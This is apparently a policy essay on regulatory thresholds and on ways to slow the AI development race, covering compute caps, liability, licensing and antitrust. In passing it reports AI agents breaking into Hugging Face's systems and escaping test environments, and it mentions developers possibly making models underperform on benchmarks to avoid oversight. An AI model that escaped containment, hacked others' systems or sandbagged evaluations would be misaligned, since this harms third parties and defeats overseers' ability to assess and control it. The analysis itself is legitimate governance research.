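French firms with 50 or more workers must, among other things, set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In tax records, there is a bulge in the number of firms starting at about 46 workers, then a sharp drop between 49 and 50. The United States has no such bulge. Garicano and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A rival model in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) also fits the pattern but gives a far smaller cost, about one year's average salary when a firm first crosses the threshold and a payroll tax of 0.04% after that.

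Many of the firms at 49 employees may not have stopped growing, since employers themselves report the number in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm sizes from social security records, which are harder for employers to manipulate, and the peak at 49 disappeared. They conclude that a large share of employers under-report, with little risk of punishment. Garicano and colleagues had also found a drop at 50 in social security data, though a less clear one, and they consider their cost estimate robust. There is strong evidence that firms respond to the limit, but it is uncertain how much they do so by staying smaller rather than by under-reporting.

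Banks give better evidence of real changes in size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought American banks with more than $10 billion in assets under a new regulator, limited their income from debit cards and required them to run stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, reported that among quarterly observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% before the law to 77% after it. The share of banks just under the line that moved above it and stayed there for the next year fell from about 15% to 7%.

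*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found an excess of banks just below $10 billion and also below $50 billion, where further rules began. The paper found no excess at either line before the law, and the excess shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. It also found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rules changed, so a general preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern. The paper estimated that crossing the lower line cost banks only 0.41% of profits and crossing the higher one a further 0.11%, much less than banks usually claimed in surveys. As in the calculation for AI, a small cost can deter those close to the line from crossing it, while banks far above it do not shrink to avoid the rules.

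The $10 billion threshold delayed most banks' growth but did not stop it. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks slowed as they approached the threshold and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The banks they bought to cross the threshold were larger and riskier than usual. We would expect such a jump if crossing brings a fixed cost, and it shows that a threshold can slow growth for a while and then make the next step more dangerous.

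AI developers could behave in the same way, but it would be hard to tell, because few are near any line and each trains a large model only once or twice a year. Liberty Street Economics had a similar problem with banks, finding too few near $50 billion to tell whether they were avoiding that line.

### Models near the legal compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Legislators chose computation because developers can calculate it in advance but often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains.

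By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below it but might not be. Two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though the figure for Opus 4 was speculative. The numbers above both thresholds are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the rules may themselves deter developers from releasing models above a threshold, which would make such forecasts too high.

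No bunching is visible in these figures. Six of the 33 models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the line, where a developer avoiding duties would not want to be. Epoch AI mentions several others just under it, including Meta's Llama-3 70B and its video generator Movie Gen. Llama-3 70B appeared more than a year before the EU duties took effect in August 2025, and Movie Gen about ten months before, so they are poor evidence of avoidance.

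Bunching could easily exist without showing up in the data. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates computation from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be listed at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. The list also ends before the EU duties began. No published study appears to have tested AI models for bunching, and there is no direct evidence that any developer has stopped short of a compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it.

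Developers could certainly do it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate training computation, from the hardware used and from the size of the model. A common version of the size method for language models is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the values that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer could go up to about 23.8 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25, and would know this before starting.

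To look for avoidance, a regulator could ask every developer selling in Europe exactly how much computation it used for each model above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and compare models planned before the duties were announced with those planned after. It would also need to check some answers against records of which chips ran and for how long, or it might repeat the French mistake of studying what firms reported.

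### Adding capability without counting it

A developer that stops below a compute threshold may still have made an equally capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to gain capability that a threshold may miss. Their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so the compute savings below are rough.

| Method | Possible saving in training computation | Treatment under the AI Act |
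|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further | None, but some rules may not count the extra training | Probably counts towards the total |
| Learning from an existing model, as in distillation | Up to about 90% | Act does not address it |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20% to 76% | Act does not cover it if both versions are below the line |
| Using more computation for each answer | About 99%, for 100 to 1,000 times as much at use | Does not count |

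Fine-tuning matters most where a law does not say whether it counts toward the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP without specifying this. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training computation, because that is roughly the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's general performance. Counting all fine-tuning would make regulators track many thousands of small adjustments, most of which use less than 1% of the original computation.

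Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer could train a large model above the line, keep it off the market, and use it to teach a model for sale that stays below the line. Under the AI Act's guidance, computation used to make synthetic training data counts toward the threshold. That might include producing the teacher's answers, but would not obviously include training the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos propose applying the duties to any model whose teacher was above the line. Regulators could enforce this only if they knew about models that companies keep for internal use.

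Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can make up for less training, but the extra computation is needed for every answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^27 and makes up the difference with 1,000 times as much computation per answer. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, the extra computation equals the reduction in training after about a billion answers. This would be inefficient for a popular chatbot, but it could suit a company that uses the model on a few valuable problems, such as its own AI research. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model.

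Developers already use these methods to cut costs and improve their models, so their use would be evidence of avoidance only if a developer just below a threshold used them more heavily than a similar developer that the law did not cover.

A compute threshold would become less meaningful over time even if no developer tried to avoid it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become steadily more capable. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold protects people only as long as developers cannot train dangerous models below it. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led EU policymakers to consider changing the EU's threshold.

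The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, so stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 is a less reliable way to avoid designation. But *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a developer might respond by making its model do badly on benchmarks.

Stopping short of a threshold can still be useful. Liberty Street Economics observes that if size itself is dangerous, rules that discourage banks from growing may be working as intended. Similarly, an AI developer that trains a smaller model and does not make up the lost capability in other ways has slowed down, whatever its motive.

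### OpenAI and Anthropic at their own thresholds

A developer cannot target a level of capability as precisely as an amount of computation. It could, however, keep a model below a capability threshold by leaving out some training, such as training on finding software flaws. That would be a good outcome, because the threshold measures the dangerous ability itself.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber abilities.

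OpenAI did not keep Astra below the "Critical" threshold or treat the threshold as a stopping point, and its policy does not rule out releasing a "Critical" model. The threshold may have contributed to OpenAI's training pause in August, though the company also cited an incident as a reason. The first "Critical" model came seven months after the first "High" cyber launch, which is consistent with a race up to the threshold but also with the general speed of progress that year.

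OpenAI and its rivals had no common line at which they could have stopped together, because each company writes its own thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. That may be right, since a model can help a capable team without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But the decision depended on where Anthropic drew the boundary between the two, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the judgement was too generous.

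### Testing effort and the power to rewrite a threshold

How hard testers work to draw out a model's abilities can determine whether it appears to cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and the model's true ability is 65. Hurried testers get 10 points less than the model could achieve, and chance moves each result up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The model will then score above 60 only 16% of the time. If better testing reduces the shortfall to 2 points, the same model will score above 60 in 73% of tests.

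A developer can report too low a figure, like the French employer who writes 49 on a form, but it may do so without meaning to. Anthropic's incomplete early tests could have produced such a figure. A company under pressure from rivals has little reason to spend extra weeks looking for an ability that would delay its release.

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it or the consequences of crossing it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Banks cannot rewrite the $10 billion limit themselves, though they can lobby for relief, as the 2018 changes show. A company has little need to keep its model below the threshold when revising the policy is easier than weakening the model.

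For capability thresholds, testing effort and revision of the thresholds therefore probably matter more than developers stopping short of them. The evidence is only a handful of decisions at two companies, and a developer that kept a model just below a threshold would leave few public traces. Outside testers could give several companies' models the same generous amount of testing time. If many models that their developers had rated just below a threshold crossed it, the problem would be weak testing by the developers. If the models stayed below, developers might be holding them there, and training records could show whether this was deliberate.

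### Graduated duties, margins and thresholds set by outsiders

Regulators can reduce the reward for stopping at the line by making duties grow gradually. Suppose that, in the calculation above, a developer pays nothing at 10^25 FLOP and $1 million for each further 10^25. Only developers planning runs of up to 1.2 × 10^25 would then stop at the line, compared with 1.7 × 10^25 under a fixed cost of $1 million. Developers planning larger runs would reduce their computation by about 17%, whereas a fixed cost would not change the size of runs that still crossed the line. A rising cost therefore gives the leaders, who matter most in a race, some reason to train with less computation.

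Real duties are harder to divide. A developer cannot run a tenth of an incident-reporting system, and each new step adds another boundary to measure and dispute. Regulators could instead require developers to prepare before they reach the threshold, for example by writing a safeguard plan when they expect to cross it within six months. Some of that work would be wasted on models that never reached the threshold, and the expense would be hardest on small companies.

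A safety margin allows for measurement error. If the developer in the testing example acted at a score of 50 instead of 60, even hurried testers would catch the dangerous model 84% of the time. The lower cutoff would also cause false alarms. A model with a true ability of 55, safely below the threshold, would trigger the safeguards 16% of the time under hurried testing and 73% of the time under good testing. OpenAI's precautionary "High" label works like a margin, and customers lose out when safeguards block harmless requests. A wide margin also gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly, so it works best with a required standard of testing.

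When outsiders set a threshold, a company cannot rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. But outsiders know less about the models and are slower to correct a bad threshold. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, reports that Congress did not adjust the $10 billion bank limit for inflation and that the limit now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow much faster. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and its guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describe training computation as an imperfect proxy.

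Regulators could instead set the line as a share of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a line would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. In a race, however, the leader moves the line for everyone. If the line is 10% of the largest run, a developer whose run is 15% of the largest has duties. If the leader then doubles its next run, the same amount of computation is 7.5% and the duties no longer apply. The faster the leader scales up, the more computation its followers can use without duties, even though their models are no less dangerous than before.

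## Agreements, audits and laws that bear on the commercial race

Companies have more reason to slow down if being first is worth less or if they bear more of the harm their speed could cause. Measures that only improve safeguards can make each model less dangerous, but they don't change companies' incentive to race. The table shows how each kind of change affects three racing companies in Gan's scenario.

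| Change | Computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| The contest for the prize is half as decisive | 8% | 49% |
| Each company counts all the danger its own speed adds | 3% | 33% |
| Every company doubles safety research to 10% of its computing power | 59% | 68% |
| Every company raises safety research to 25% | 75% | 54% |

When the contest is half as decisive, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating an otherwise equal rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5. The changes differ in size, so the table does not rank them. Companies slow down in the second and third rows. They speed up in the last two, which cancels part of the benefit of the extra safety research.

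### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a plan for pacing AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

He proposed that every leading company host outside evaluators with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, a step that concerns the race between states.

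The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Such evaluators can improve safeguards and tell outsiders what a company is doing, but only the limits on progress would directly reduce the reward for hurrying.

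Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but committed to much less than it proposed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone, which is consistent with Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves little.

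Hassabis connected the essay to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body. According to Business Standard, this body would test the most advanced models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Its testing would affect only safeguards, but by coordinating a slowdown it could set a common rule, provided that every leading developer belonged to it and none could ignore its decisions. Musk preferred that competitors review each other's models before release. The reviewers would know the technology well, but each company would also learn how close its rivals were.

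### Why competition law makes a joint slowdown risky

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might put a coordinated pause in this category, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop and release products.

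Safety might not be a good defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI developers more leniently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had decided whether to do so.

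The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table sets out these versions alongside Felstead's assessment of the risk.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Who has to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody |
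| Developers agree to pause together | High | Those that signed |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Lower, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor's clients |
| A law requires developers to test and pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Every developer the law covers |

An agreement between companies is more likely to last if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

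Miller (2026) recounts in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A promise by federal agencies not to sue would only partly protect the companies, because state attorneys general could still bring cases and private plaintiffs could claim three times their losses. Full protection would probably have to come from Congress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide that the law firm Holland & Knight published after Amodei's essay, says that current statutes give only partial protection. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically.

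By June 2026, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI companies. The agencies had not issued new guidance when Felstead wrote at the end of that month. He wanted the new guidance to explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause, which would help lawyers even if it did not bind the courts.

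Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. He is right about admitting evaluators and delaying its own model, since OpenAI can do both without an agreement with a rival. But the exemption matters for a joint limit on speed, which is the part of Amodei's plan most likely to slow the race.

An exemption could still be too broad. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on research from agreements on prices or output. In the model, companies under a common rule move computing power from research to serving customers, so customers would get more use of today's AI systems but wait longer for better ones. The model leaves out prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. A narrow exemption could let companies agree on testing standards and research limits while leaving them liable for fixing prices or dividing up customers.

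### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of its wording. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
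- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has any problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and oversees repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said that turning the steps into law later might make sense. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one.

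Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each company can still put as much computing power as it likes into capability research. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would cancel part of the benefit by speeding up. A law requiring the four layers would still let each company choose its speed.

The argument is sound on speed, but audits can help in ways the model does not include. An auditor might find a badly protected training system before an AI agent escapes from it. Audits could also help companies hold each other to an agreed pace, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest for embedded evaluators. However, the signatories have not agreed on a pace and do not have to publish their audits.

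### What companies had carried out by December 2026

Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to Amodei's second essay on pacing. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research run a pilot review of its internal systems. thezvi was glad that companies were letting evaluators in, but wrote that the companies were not giving the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

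If a company pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to the proposal, says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The right to publish unfavourable findings reduces this problem, but the company could still replace the evaluator when the contract ended. Evaluators would be more independent if a public body chose them and paid them from a levy on the industry.

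Anthropic had also begun to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, not just of releasing them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on later models. This plan and the company's six-week delay in training show that a company can take some steps on its own. The companies do not appear to have agreed on any joint limit on speed.

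### Liability and harms too large to pay for

A company has less reason to rush if it must compensate the people it harms. Suppose that finishing a model two months early would earn a company an extra $3 billion but raise by two percentage points the chance of an accident that costs outsiders $300 billion. The expected extra harm is $6 billion. The company does better by waiting if it must pay for all of that harm, but by hurrying if it will pay for none.

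A company can't pay more than it owns. If it had only $100 billion, the added risk would cost it $2 billion on average, and hurrying would be profitable. In this example, liability deters only companies worth more than $150 billion. Liability is therefore weakest for a small company taking large risks. Even a rich company may be worth much less after a serious accident, when the victims make their claims.

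Liability does not deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would destroy it anyway. In Gan's model, every company loses everything in a catastrophe, so a court could take nothing more. Liability would work better against accidents like the one Amodei fears, in which AI agents take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It could also give companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents that have the same causes as larger ones.

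Compulsory insurance could increase the money available to victims. It would also make companies more careful if insurers charged careless companies more. But insurers would find it hard to price coverage for an event that has never happened, and might refuse to cover the largest losses.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law, but he does not think liability is enough by itself. Courts would have to decide how much care was reasonable. If they relied on what other developers did, a race that lowered safety everywhere would also lower the legal standard. Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would still have a reason to hurry, because it would benefit from winning the race.

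### Licences and waiting periods

Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model above a certain level. Amodei's November proposal comes close to this. Government agencies or licensed private testers would run compulsory tests, and the authorities could block a model they judged unsafe, according to InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

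A licensing requirement can delay every developer equally. If the three nearly level developers in the earlier example each had to do twenty weeks of safeguard work to get a licence, they would release in weeks 20, 23 and 25, and none would lose its place by doing the work.

But developers would still have a reason to hurry. One that finished its model a week earlier could apply and release a week earlier, so the licence would protect the safety work without slowing the race to finish the model. Developers might also compete to satisfy the testers sooner, which would reward good safety engineering if the tests were hard to fool and clever presentation otherwise. The regulator would also have to process all applications equally quickly, since a company kept waiting could lose its place in the race.

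Amodei's proposed law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. In Gan's scenario, a company that fell 90 days behind because it waited alone would reduce its odds of beating an evenly matched rival by about 20%. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would reduce them by about 3%. If every company waited equally long, none would lose ground. A wait would add time for safety work, but less than its full length, because companies could continue their research with older models.

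The last of Amodei's five principles goes further by letting the authorities block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would gain little by racing to such a limit if it then had to stop until safeguards caught up. This is the measure in his proposal closest to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a regulator in place of the threat of retaliation. To enforce it, the regulator would have to measure both capabilities and safeguards well enough to withstand a legal challenge.

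### The laws in force and the next Congress

The EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier models (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act do not limit how fast a company that complies with them may develop its next model, though complying takes some time. The EU duties for models above the Act's compute threshold all concern safeguards. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

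thezvi doubts that reporting requirements alone can make a reluctant company careful. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy beside it, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and follow another. Two documents do not necessarily mean less safety, but a regulator that reads only the official one may learn little about how a company makes decisions.

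Federal legislation had largely stalled by November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and will take control in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators, so a bill that all of them supported would need four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, eleven of them Republican, and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones.

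Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. An enforceable ban would remove the reward for reaching that level first, though companies could still race to build the most capable model below it.

### Whether rules protect the companies already in front

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules in order to keep others out. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls embedded evaluators a classic way of raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has chosen for itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. Trump made a cruder version of the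 argument, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them.

How much a rule burdens newcomers depends on its cost and on who has to follow it. Duties costing $1 million would add only about 1% to the $100 million cost of a training run at California's threshold, and a newcomer below the threshold would be exempt. But if The American Conservative's figure for the Accenture contract is right, Anthropic pays $200 million a year, twice the cost of such a run. A law that required every developer above the threshold to buy the same service would keep many of them out. A levy proportional to revenue would avoid this.

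A speed limit could protect incumbents even if compliance cost nothing. If every company has to slow down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and a newcomer cannot catch up by working faster. A limit tied to the state of safeguards instead stops the leader first and lets others catch up to the same level. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against an equal slowdown than against the last of Amodei's principles, although that principle would also stop a newcomer from overtaking the leader.

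Il Foglio's criticism is only partly about motives. In *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), the newspaper accepts that admitting evaluators is a credible commitment, because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality. But it questions the need for a global agreement on the pace of AI to stop agents escaping from a badly configured test environment. It would prefer certified containment, tighter limits on what agents can access, quick incident reports and full liability for negligent releases.

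These remedies address known failures more directly than a slowdown would, and companies could adopt them sooner. But OpenAI strengthened its systems after the summer's incidents and still had another incident in September. That one failure is evidence that fixing the test environment was not enough, though it does not prove that companies need more time. The remedies are also compatible with a speed limit, which would give companies time to build better containment.

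### Whether competition can reward safer developers

Competition might also make companies more careful if customers and staff preferred the safer ones, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but notes that applicants have a reason to tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, so other companies may get an exaggerated impression of how much recruits care.

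Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to ABC News that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by reliability and years without a crash. If customers chose AI that way, a head start would win a company fewer of them, and companies would have less reason to hurry. But airline crashes kill the airlines' passengers, while the worst harms from AI may fall on people who never bought the product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, they harmed another company, not OpenAI's customers. Customers will reward reliability more readily when the failures affect them, as when an agent deletes their files.

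OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, which is some evidence for a race to the top, but doing so did not require OpenAI to delay a model. Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test, because a rival that matched it would have to give up time it could have used to pull ahead.

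## Caps on training compute

A delay like Anthropic's would put a company at less of a disadvantage under a compute cap, which limits how much computation any developer may use for training. A faster company would still have to stop at the cap, and its rivals could then catch up.

### How a cap would shrink the prize

Suppose two developers each train models with 4.5 times as much computation every year, and one is six months behind the other. That growth rate is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that training computation for leading language models grows by a factor of four to five each year. The leader's newest model is then trained with about 2.1 times as much computation as its rival's. Without a cap, this advantage lasts as long as both keep growing at that rate, and the leader may widen it if its models speed up its research.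 With a cap, the leader reaches the limit first, and its rival reaches the same limit six months later.

Being first is still an advantage for those six months, so developers may hurry towards the cap. But larger training runs can no longer give a developer a lead big enough to decide the race. In Gan's scenario, removing the reward for arriving first removes most of the danger, but a cap would remove only the part of that reward that comes from training with more compute.

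The compute thresholds in European and Californian law do not have this effect, because a developer that accepts the duties they impose can keep training larger models. A cap would prohibit training above the limit, regardless of what the developer paid or what precautions it took. A cluster of models just below the limit would be a sign that the cap was working.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted an early treaty of this kind. They thought the race would probably continue unless national or international regulation stopped it.

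### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This cap, which they call the "Strict Threshold", has exemptions only for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

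In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a second cap on how fast an AI system may run.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | At most 10^23 FLOP | Counts towards the cap |
| Cap on running a model | None | 10^20 FLOP per second |
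| Where oversight begins | 10^22 FLOP, with prior approval | 10^25 FLOP, with registration |

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The MIRI draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 of them without monitoring. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so Aguirre's speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running one AI system. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 used 460 times as much computation as Scher and colleagues would allow, and just under half as much as Aguirre would allow. If the largest runs have kept growing by a factor of 4.5 a year since Grok-3 appeared in early 2025, they passed Aguirre's cap before the end of that year.

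The two proposals differ so much because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they chose a figure below the level they consider dangerous, leaving some room for methods to improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Since anyone can download some of these, the draft lets people use them but not improve them with a lot of further training. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and relies on strict liability and licensing to deal with weaker systems. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

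*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other suggested compute thresholds, including 10^24 FLOP from Trager and others and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. It also notes disagreement over whether to count only a model's initial training or also later training and use. Aguirre counts nearly everything that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any larger model used to teach it, so a developer could not avoid his cap by distillation. But he leaves out trial runs that people examine and discard, so a developer could make ten runs of 10^27 FLOP and keep the best.

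Two proposals from 2026, the last of Amodei's principles and the ban that Sanders and Casar want, would limit capability itself. Such limits target the danger more directly, but regulators can measure a model's abilities only once it exists.

### Who could change the cap, and when it would end

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn how capable they had become, and adjust the cap. Its head could change the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change.

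Scher and colleagues think that letting either country veto changes would protect the cap from short-term pressure to relax it. However, either country could also block a reduction, and an unchanged cap would allow more capable models each year as training methods improve.

The proposed cap would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting it, governments might require that the field of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over several years. Other possible conditions are a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

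Aguirre's plan could start in the US, where the government would ask companies to stop any training run above the cap. It would tell other governments that it might lift this pause if they did not take similar steps. The pause might not last long if they didn't, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Later, an international agency would agree on limits with its member states. It could lower the limits to offset better training methods, or raise them if developers could offer something like a proof of safety.

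### How better methods erode a cap

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap can reach the capability that initially required a run *a^t* times as large. The table applies this to a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

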